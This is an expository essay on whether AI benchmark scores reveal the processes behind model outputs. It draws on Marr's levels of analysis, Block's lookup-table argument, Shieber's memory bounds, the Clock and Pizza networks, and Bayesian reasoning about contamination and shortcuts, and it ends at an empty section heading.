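# Whether benchmark outputs reveal the processes that generate AI behaviour

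## Outputs, scores and the processes behind them

An artificial intelligence benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems' outputs. The tasks may be competition mathematics, programming exercises or multiple-choice questions about law, and the score is usually the share of correct answers. Although the score measures only the answers, people often use it to draw conclusions about process, meaning the sequence of computations that leads from the question to the answer. Some readers take a high mark in mathematics to show that a system reasons or plans. Others suspect that it has memorised the problems, or suppose that it must try many solutions before settling on one.

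Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them according to the surrounding tokens. By the last layer, the list for "bank" in a sentence about a river differs a good deal from the one in a sentence about a deposit. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and benchmarks do not record them.

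From the final activations the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is set by whoever runs the model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which only three tokens can follow "The dog chased". With scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86. At 2, the three probabilities are roughly 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at these two temperatures, which does not follow from its own formula.) The network and its scores are the same in each case,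 so the variety of a model's outputs depends partly on a setting outside the network.

The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) therefore treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. A complete record of its input-output behaviour would list the probability of every possible output for every possible input. Nobody has such a record for any real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens.

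Many recent models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text with working, guesses and checks, before the final answer. They generate the trace and the answer in the same way, one token at a time, and add each new token to the input, so a partial result in the trace can affect everything after it. But the trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not show what determined the answer.

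The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, in small steps that raise the probability of each token that actually came next in a very large body of text. Dolma, an openly published collection that Barolo describes, holds three trillion tokens. The trained model represents what text tends to look like, so a high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

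Developers often add a later training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the training algorithm makes answers that pass more probable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical checks. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that large-scale RLVR tends to lengthen the reasoning trace. Checkers also reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes. When the program checks only the final answer, RLVR resembles a benchmark in that it scores the outcome regardless of how the model reached it.

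### From a distribution to a score

Suppose a benchmark contains the question 27 + 58. A model gives 85 a probability of 0.70 and 75 a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other numbers. The probability on 75 is a clue to the process behind the model's answers, because forgetting to carry gives 75.

The tester draws one answer, and it happens to be 85. The record doesn't show that 75 had a probability of 0.20, or that three runs in ten would have gone wrong. The scoring rule then turns the answer into a 1 if it is right or a 0 if it is wrong, so a near miss of 75 and an absurd 4,000 would both become 0. This step normally also discards any reasoning trace the model wrote. Then the tester averages the scores over all the questions, and the average doesn't show which ones the system got right. A score of 40 out of 50 fits $\binom{50}{10}$ different patterns of right and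 wrong answers, a little over ten billion.

The average can also be the same for two different kinds of system. One might have an 80% chance of answering each of the 50 questions correctly, while another always gets the same 40 right and the other ten wrong. Over repeated runs, the first system's score would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.8 questions, while the second would score exactly 40 every time. A single run is not enough to tell them apart. Published scores are often estimates of pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged across questions in this way.

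*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, count the letters in a list. The model was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. A test with equal numbers of both cases would have produced an average score of 57%, which would have hidden this evidence about how the model arrives at a number.

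For reasons like these, Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, wants evaluations to capture distributions instead of single verdicts. She writes mainly about questions of value, where people disagree and there is no answer key, so the case for keeping the distribution is stronger there than in arithmetic. Testers have a good reason for discarding so much, though, because two numbers are much easier to compare than two distributions over $10^{47}$ sequences.

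### Three calculators with the same score

Three hypothetical systems take a benchmark of 50 additions of two-digit numbers. The first looks up stored answers, which cover 40 of the questions, and returns nothing for the rest. The second adds the tens and adds the units but never carries. The third uses the standard school procedure, including carrying, but misreads every 7 as a 1.

Forty of the questions involve neither carrying nor a 7, and these are the forty in the table. The other ten involve both. All three systems therefore score 40 out of 50 and fail on the same ten questions.

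| | 23 + 45 (on the test) | 27 + 58 (on the test) | 31 + 46 (new) | 36 + 48 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 68 | 85 | 77 | 84 |
| Stored answers | 68 | none | none | none |
| Rule of thumb | 68 | 75 | 77 | 74 |
| Standard procedure | 68 | 79 | 77 | 84 |

The three systems even get the same questions right and wrong. Their wrong answers differ, but the scoring rule doesn't record them. Two new questions are enough to separate the systems, though only because whoever chose them knew what to look for. The score is also a poor guide to how to repair a system or how it will perform in future use. A new digit reader would make the third system perfect, while the first cannot add at all.

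Questions on real benchmarks can also be answered correctly by different processes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) quotes an item from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that describes the argument that a lack of evidence proves something and asks for the name of the fallacy. Recalling a definition is enough to answer "appeal to ignorance", and someone who had never met the term could hardly work it out. Other items can be answered from a strong association between words in the question and words in one of the options. Nwadike and colleagues infer that accuracy alone does not show which of these methods a model used, which is hard to dispute for items like theirs.

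### Three levels of process

"Process" can mean several things. The usual way to separate them comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition is the operation that fits our expectations about shopping, such as that the order of the goods should not change the bill. The second level is the algorithm and how it represents its inputs and outputs, such as the rule for carrying and the use of decimal digits. The third is the physical device. A child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, though the physical medium is very different. Marr's other example is a machine made of Tinkertoys (a wooden construction set) that plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose.

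The levels constrain one another only loosely. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), an earlier working paper with four levels, points out that a digital computer and an arrangement of lasers and photographic plates can both carry out a Fourier transform, a standard operation on signals, by different algorithms. Poggio, who had worked out the scheme with Marr, later added learning and evolution on top in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) and conceded that any such list is somewhat arbitrary. Adding learning is still useful here, because how a system acquired its algorithm is a separate question from what the algorithm is.

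In the calculator example, the score is not enough to identify even the top level, the function each system computes. The three systems compute different functions, and only the third comes close to addition. Their algorithms also differ, and Marr expected such differences to show in the errors, since different algorithms tend to fail differently when pushed to their limits. The third system's fault is in how it takes in digits, and its carrying procedure is sound.

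Ku and colleagues connect the top level of a language model with its training objective, which is to predict the next token. The second level covers the representations and procedures the model has learned, and the third covers its artificial neurons and their connections. They warn that the lower two levels are less clearly separate in neural networks, because nobody wrote the algorithm separately from the network that runs it.

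A study of arithmetic gives examples of claims at each level. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models, including Llama3-8B, short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component with those from an unrelated prompt, "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers, some 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. One of these neurons becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many such neurons together raise the score of 158, the correct answer to "226 − 68 =".

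The claim that the model gives 158 is about the function. The claim that it gets there by what Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics", rather than by the school procedure or plain memory, is about the algorithm. The claim that a particular neuron in layer 24 responds to a particular range is about the implementation. All three can be true at once, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others, so a claim about process needs to specify its level. The heuristics finding is limited because the models are old by now, they answered in a single step without a reasoning trace, and the researchers located the relevant components using only prompts that the models got right.

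### Search and the places where it can happen

Search means producing candidate answers or steps, judging them, and keeping, changing or dropping them. Its breadth is the number of distinct candidates or approaches tried, regardless of how far each is pursued. For example, glancing into ten rooms for a lost key is a broader search than going through one room thoroughly.

Nwadike and colleagues define search differently, as any procedure whose next step and stopping point both depend on intermediate results. The rule "halve an even number, triple an odd one and add one, stop at 1" meets this definition but never considers an alternative. Breadth has no meaning for such a procedure, so the narrower definition is better here. A definition would also be too broad if it counted the scoring of a model's entire vocabulary before every token as search. Every model would then search broadly all the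 time, and the claim would be empty.

Search can take place during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the main difficulty of RLVR as exploring a large space of responses when few of them earn a reward. A model may fail thousands of times in training before it can produce an answer at the first try, and it need not repeat that search during the test.

A single pass through the network uses a fixed number of layers. Nwadike and colleagues draw on theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal to argue that a pass therefore cannot run a chain of dependent steps that grows with the difficulty of the problem. This limits sequential steps more than parallel ones, so a pass could still score several candidates at once. The arithmetic neurons do something similar, with each adding weight to its own set of numbers.

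A reasoning trace loosens the limit because the model can write down a partial result, test it and start again until it reaches its token budget. But it can just as easily use a long trace to follow one idea to the end.

Search may also occur in repeated sampling. A tester may draw a hundred answers to the same question and submit the most common one, or one that passes a check. Sampling without such a vote or check is not search in the sense used here, because it produces candidate answers without evaluating them.

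Finally, a model may run inside a harness, which is software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. A harness for programming tasks might run the model's code, return the error message and request a new version until the tests pass. The model may then propose only one version per round while the combined system tries dozens, so the benchmark score measures the model and harness together.

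This leaves two questions. The first is what a system's outputs can show about its process at each of Marr's levels. The second is whether a high score implies a broad search and, if so, in which of these places it happened.

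## Why the same outputs can come from different processes

The three calculators were invented, and their questions were picked to make their scores match, but the problem they illustrate is general. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. The argument that benchmarks face this problem has three premises.

1. A benchmark records a system's outputs and leaves out the computation behind them.
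2. More than one process can produce the outputs on record.
3. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the other.

It follows that the record cannot favour any one of the processes that would have produced it with the same probability.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and premise 3 is a standard principle of statistical reasoning, so premise 2 is the most open to dispute. Whether it holds depends on how much "the outputs on record" covers. Even if the conclusion is true, one process may be far more plausible than another on other grounds, such as how engineers built the system, and another kind of evidence might settle the matter.

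### Three strengths of "same outputs"

The weakest sense is an equal score. The three calculators had one, but anyone who reads their wrong answers can tell them apart.

In a stronger sense, two systems have the same outputs if they give the same answer to every question on a finite test. The test results can't distinguish them, though another question might. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, so a test of 50 leaves 8,050 sums untried. If a system may answer each of those with any whole number from 20 to 198, about $10^{18{,}135}$ different functions match correct addition on the whole test, whatever they return for the other sums. Nearly all of them are absurd, but the tester has to exclude them using prior beliefs about how calculators behave, because they all fit the 50 answers.

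Two models can also give the same answer in a single run while assigning it different probabilities, but repeated runs reveal the difference. Suppose a tester asks a model for 27 + 58 twenty times and gets 85 every time. A model that gives 85 a probability of 0.70 would have only a 0.0008 chance of answering 85 all twenty times ($0.70^{20}$), so the evidence favours a model that always answers 85 by about 1,250 to 1.

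In the strongest sense, two processes give the same probability to every possible output for every possible input. More questions and more samples are then useless. Call the processes $A$ and $B$, and let the data $D$ be any list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with the outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that the tester observed. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far the data favour $A$ over $B$, is

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_A(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_B(y_i \mid x_i)} = 1,$$

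because the top and bottom of every fraction are equal by assumption. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Someone who began by thinking $A$ three times as probable as $B$ should still think so after a million questions. Clever questioning doesn't help either. The tester may choose each question in the light of earlier answers, but would make the same choices whichever process was answering, so the probabilities of those choices cancel. In a conversation, everything typed so far counts as part of the input.

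The derivation covers only inputs and outputs. Response time, memory use and electricity use are not outputs in this sense, and two processes that produce identical text might differ greatly in all three.

In Marr's terms, two systems that match in the strongest sense compute the same function and can differ only in their algorithm or physical device. No tester could establish such a match for a real language model by sampling its outputs. People who report that two models "perform the same" nearly always mean that the models got equal scores, or at most that they gave the same answers on a finite test. Philosophers have nevertheless learned a good deal from imagining a machine whose conversation could not reveal that it was a machine.

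### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person, and tries to work out which is which. The computer does well if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart.

In their introduction to the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a designer could in principle give a machine an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible input. The machine would look up each reply in what they called a dictionary, using the latest remark and the conversation so far. With a suitable dictionary it would pass Turing's test, yet few people would call this thinking.

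The philosopher Ned Block (1981) worked the idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He considers every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because a person can type only so many letters in that time. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these strings on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and continues this way for the hour. Block calls it a string-searcher,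 but it only looks up strings, as one looks up a name in a phone book, and never judges one reply against another.

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His machine has that capacity for an hour-long conversation, but he writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. So the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

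In reply to the objection that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its makers, Block says that engineers could build general methods of learning and problem-solving into a machine, and the solutions it found would be its own. The string-searcher is different because a programmer thought of each of its jokes. Block also addresses the worry that psychologism would lead people to dismiss anything that works differently from a human brain. He imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose psychology works on quite different principles, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one kind of process as a source of intelligence but leaves many others open.

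Block's argument depends on the judgement that the table is unintelligent. He adds in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. He thinks it is unintelligent because its processing is too elementary and lacks a certain "richness", though he admits that he can't say much about what richness consists of. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this explanation and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

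The argument about benchmarks doesn't depend on whether the machine is intelligent. Aunt Bertha works out what to say and the machine reads it off a tape, so the processes differ, but their replies could have the same probabilities over an hour of conversation.

### Whether the table could exist

Block worked out the size of the table himself. He took an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

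$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

strings. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each remark, saves a lot of repetition, because only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities. That still leaves $10^{750}$ branches.

Block answers that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample defeats such a claim. He also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, which would let a small tape there hold unlimited information. More practically, he suggests combining a smaller tree with conversational tricks like those of ELIZA, the 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Most people would get bored in a long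 test, and the machine need only converse as well as they would.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that Block is right in principle. He asks how much a test can show if it only has to give overwhelming statistical evidence, rather than logical proof, and if the machine has to exist in something like the actual universe.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), he calculates how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain. People speak at about 200 words a minute. Shieber allows five letters to a word and one bit of information per letter, a low figure because English is so predictable. That makes 16.7 bits a second, so each further second multiplies the number of plausible conversations by about 100,000. If the store holds $N$ bits, it runs out after

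$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7} \text{ seconds.}$$

Shieber supposes that the store fills the universe and holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres across and far smaller than anything engineers could use. On his figures, $N$ is about $4.9 \times 10^{183}$ and the table covers 36.6 seconds of conversation. (He uses $1.616 \times 10^{35}$ Planck lengths to the metre instead of about $6.2 \times 10^{34}$. Correcting this divides the storage by almost 18 but shortens the conversation by only a quarter of a second.) A universe ten times as old, with a thousand times the volume, would add 0.6 seconds.

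A store that size could not answer in time, because a signal would take billions of years to cross it. If a signal must be able to reach the edge of the store and return during the test, Shieber's limit on the length of conversation the table can cover falls to 26.9 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), his summary for general readers, gives the limit as "a few seconds", which fits the 5.6-second figure better than the general bound of 26.9 seconds.

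Block has shown that sensible behaviour does not logically entail any particular process, and this holds however much storage a lookup table would need. But facts about the actual universe can still help rule out some processes in an actual machine. Jack Copeland makes this point in his introduction to Turing's paper. The lookup table shows that a machine could pass without thinking in some possible world very different from ours, but Turing needed only the claim that this doesn't happen in our world. If a machine converses sensibly for an hour on topics the interrogator chooses, it cannot be reading every reply from a complete table, so something in it must be constructing replies to remarks that nobody listed in advance.

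That is evidence about process, but it rules out only one process and leaves many others possible, including Block's hybrid. Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument but has not shown that the test is sufficient for intelligence.

A system could answer every question on a fixed benchmark by looking up stored answers. A table of 10,000 questions and answers at 1,000 characters each takes up ten megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The argument that such a table would be too large works for open conversation, which could go in vastly more ways than any memory could hold, but not for a published list of questions.

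### Two ways to add on a clock face

Nobody has built Block's machine, but networks trained in the ordinary way can also reach the same answers by different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which the numbers wrap round to 0 after 58, as the hours on a clock wrap round after 12. There are only $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible questions, so the researchers could check every one. They found that networks with perfect accuracy worked in at least two ways.

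The two methods differ, but both place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, where 8 + 7 comes to 3 o'clock.

The method that the researchers call the Clock adds angles. Eight o'clock is at 240 degrees and seven o'clock at 210, which makes 450 degrees, or one full turn and 90 degrees. That is 3 o'clock. The network stores each number $a$ as a pair of coordinates, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing around the circle. It obtains the coordinates of the sum by multiplication:

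$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

with a similar formula for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies in the direction of half past seven. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies in the direction of half past one, exactly opposite. All the pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, apart from pairs whose midpoint is the centre itself. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The score for candidate $c$ is

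$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 8 and 7 it is 0.97. For 10 and 5, which also add up to 3 on the clock, it is only 0.26, so the evidence for the right answer is much weaker. For 9 and 3 the midpoint is the centre of the clock, so the method cannot identify the answer. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks therefore use several circles at once with different spacings, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

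Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the methods apart. They checked whether the score of the correct answer varied with the difference between the two numbers, as the extra factor predicts for the Pizza but not for the Clock. They also examined gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an internal quantity changes slightly. The Pizza starts by adding the two numbers' representations, so a small change to either has the same effect, whereas the Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. They also found that small changes to a network's design or random starting point could make it learn a different method, and that some networks used more than one method in parallel.

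Both kinds of network would answer all 3,481 questions correctly, so even an exhaustive benchmark cannot distinguish them if it records only the top answer. But their scores for the candidate answers differ, and softmax turns those scores into different probabilities. Someone who could read all the probabilities might, in principle, distinguish the two methods without examining the network's internals.

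### The same function with different insides

Networks can also match in the strongest sense and still differ inside. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps. An input $x$ is a list of numbers. The network multiplies it by a table of weights $W_1$ to get a hidden representation, $h = W_1 x$, and multiplies that by a second table to get the output, $W_2 W_1 x$. Now choose any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and replace $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

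$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The hidden representation has changed from $h$ to $Qh$, but the output is the same for every input, so no behavioural data could distinguish the new network from the old one.

Braun and colleagues work out every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible, and find that the hidden representations can vary widely among these solutions. In one example, the task is to give each item's place in a hierarchy. They choose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. The similarities between hidden representations then depend on an arbitrary choice of weights and do not reflect the hierarchy. If the weights must be as small as possible overall, the training data alone determine these similarities, although the whole arrangement can still be rotated or reflected.

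The two networks differ at Marr's second level, which includes the representation as well as the procedure, though they differ less deeply than the Clock and the Pizza. One could object that they run a single process written in different coordinates, since both multiply by one table and then by another.

The difference can still have consequences. A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show why. Let the output be $w_2 w_1 x$, and suppose the task is to multiply by 4. One network has weights 2 and 2, and another has 0.1 and 40. If someone adds an error to the input, both networks multiply it by 4, so they suffer equally. But if someone disturbs the weights themselves, adding independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, the number by which the network multiplies varies with a standard deviation of about

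$$0.1\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}.$$

This is 0.28 for the balanced network and 4 for the other, which is as large as the number the network is supposed to multiply by.

Braun and colleagues prove that a linear network can be robust to noisy inputs, or perform well on new data, without using hidden representations that reflect the task. To be robust to noise in its weights, however, it must use such representations. In their simulations, these principles carry over to nonlinear networks, but this does not show that they hold for large language models.

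### Whether process should count

Turing had good reasons for judging by behaviour. He thought that settling the meaning of "think" from ordinary usage would end in something like an opinion poll, and the game gave people a question they could investigate. He also pointed out that nobody has direct access to another person's thoughts. Copeland stresses that Turing offered the game as a criterion and denied that it was a definition. A machine might think in its own way and still fail the game, just as a person pretending to be a machine would fail by being slow at arithmetic.

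According to Shieber, people who reject the test think intelligence is like a cold, because someone can have the symptoms without the germ. Those who accept it think intelligence is like fluency in Italian, and it would be silly to say that someone who had just spoken perfect Italian for an hour was faking. Block uses his table to try to show that sensible conversation can be faked.

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that AI benchmarks inherited from Turing the view that only behaviour counts as evidence. He compares this with psychology between about 1913 and the late 1950s, when behaviourists treated mental processes as outside the reach of science. He says researchers now report benchmark scores as evidence that a system reasons or understands, but don't examine how it got its answers. He would still use behavioural evidence, but not treat it as enough on its own.

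His best argument is his reply to Turing's point about other people. When someone says they are in pain, listeners also know that the speaker has a nervous system like theirs, grew up learning what pain is and belongs to a species for which pain is useful. They have no such background knowledge about a machine. This knowledge sets the prior odds, and when behaviour cannot separate two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the conclusion depends only on those odds. An inference from behaviour that is safe for people may therefore be unsafe for a language model that gives the same replies.

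A behavioural test can separate a system that reasons from one that has memorised a lookup table unless the two match on every input, so Konigsberg overstates the problem when he says that no such test could. Systems that match on a finite test may still differ on other questions, and two further questions were enough to separate the calculators. His argument is stronger for claims about algorithms that give the same top answers on every input, as the Clock and the Pizza do.

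Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, make a stronger claim, that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising. Systems with the same input-output behaviour are "weakly equivalent". Systems that also use the same algorithm on the same basic operations meet a much stricter standard, which they call "hard" equivalence and consider unreasonable for comparing brains with computers. Their own standard lies in between and asks how far two systems share seven features:

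- trial and revision
- returning to a problem over time
- tolerating uncertainty
- responding to feedback from the material
- judging which problems are worth pursuing
- being answerable to others
- being changed by the work

Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still predicts these choices well when testers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use their meaning. Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to a person. Yet the evidence is behavioural, since testers changed the input and found that the output matched people's choices for only some inputs.

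The seven features are useful for asking whether an AI agent revises its work or only produces text that looks like revision. They are a rather coarse test for differences in process generally. They would hardly distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, since neither revises an attempt when adding two numbers. Someone could also accept that being answerable to others matters to human intelligence without thinking that a theorem-prover needs it. Block's claim is more modest and easier to defend, since it requires only that some processes, such as reading replies off a tape, don't count as intelligent.

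### When the difference matters to a user

Many users want to know whether a system will keep giving good answers, not whether it deserves to be called intelligent. If its input-output behaviour stays fixed, and they know its output for every input they will ever give it, the process makes no difference to the quality of the answers. Turing's approach suits this situation well, but it fails to cover three kinds of change.

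Systems that produce the same outputs by different processes most commonly diverge when the inputs change. Equal answers on a finite test are weak evidence that two systems will agree on a question unlike any of the test items. For example, a calculator that only looks up stored answers to 40 sums is reliable on those sums and useless on any others. Knowing the process lets someone predict where a system will fail, and testers can get some of the same benefit by altering the test items.

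Noise is another, and its effect depends on where it enters. A misspelt word in a prompt is noise in the input, and two systems that behave the same way on every input will respond to it with the same probabilities. Rounding a model's weights so that it fits on a cheaper computer adds noise to the weights instead. The network with weights 2 and 2 and the network with weights 0.1 and 40 are indistinguishable before such a change but can be very different after it.

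Systems that behave the same can also behave differently after further training. Suppose a developer gives those two small networks the same new example and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the step is small enough, the number by which each network multiplies changes by an amount proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. That sum is 8 for the balanced network and about 1,600 for the other, so the same example changes the second network's multiplier about 200 times as much. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents therefore can't rely on tests of the original, even if another model with identical answers performed well after the same training.

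## What a benchmark score rules in and rules out

Many processes can produce the same benchmark score, but a score is still evidence against any process that would probably have produced a different one.

Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture at a machine-learning conference, recounts the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling, but Hans could also perform when the trainer was away, and a 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He was watching people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. Sending the trainer away had ruled out signals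 from the trainer, but not from the questioner.

### How far a score should move belief

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester thinks a model is equally likely to solve arithmetic word problems by a general procedure, $G$, or by recalling stored answers, $R$. A model with the general procedure has a probability of 0.9 of scoring highly on a published benchmark. A model that relies on recall has a probability of 0.8, because most of the questions have been online for years. The model scores highly, and Bayes' rule gives

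$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{high score})}{P(R \mid \text{high score})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} = 1.125,$$

which is a probability of about 0.53 for the general procedure. The tester has learned almost nothing, however impressive the score looks.

The tester then changes the numbers in every question, so that the stored answers are wrong. A high score still has a probability of 0.9 under the general procedure, but only 0.1 under recall. If the model scores highly again, the odds rise ninefold to about 10 to 1, and the probability of the general procedure rises to 0.91. A low score would cut it to 0.11. The altered test is informative because a high score is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and the tester can work that out before running it.

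The calculation assumes that, for a given process, the result of one test doesn't change the chances on the other, and that there are only two candidate processes. Suppose the tester adds a third, a shortcut such as adding up whatever numbers appear in the question, and starts with a probability of one third for each. The shortcut has a probability of 0.8 of scoring highly on the original questions and 0.9 on the altered ones, since it works with any numbers. After two high scores, the probabilities are 0.50 for the general procedure, 0.05 for recall and 0.45 for the shortcut. The scores make recall unlikely but barely separate the other two, because a test only rules out processes that would probably have failed it.

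### Three rivals to the intended process

Mitchell lists several reasons why a benchmark score may overstate what a system can do. Three of them are alternative explanations of how the system got its answers.

Contamination means the test questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data. The model can then reproduce an answer, much as one of the three calculators did. Mitchell thinks contamination is fairly common.

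A model can also work out an answer from similar questions and answers, without having seen the question itself. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which other researchers gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose from the low-anxiety range to the high-anxiety range when a story about a traumatic event came first, and a relaxation text then brought the score down again. But textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts describe how people respond to trauma and relaxation, so a model could produce the same pattern by extrapolating from them. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out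 this explanation.

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. If the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct, a system can do well by picking it.

These rival explanations call for different precautions. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles discussed below, published 800 of them and kept 200 back for private tests. Keeping questions private protects well against contamination but much less against shortcuts, because new questions by the same designer may well contain the same accidental patterns. Retrieval is harder to separate from the intended process, because a student who recognises a type of problem and applies a familiar method is also drawing on similar cases. It is therefore useful to find out how much a question can differ from familiar ones before the answers go wrong.

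### When a capable system fails

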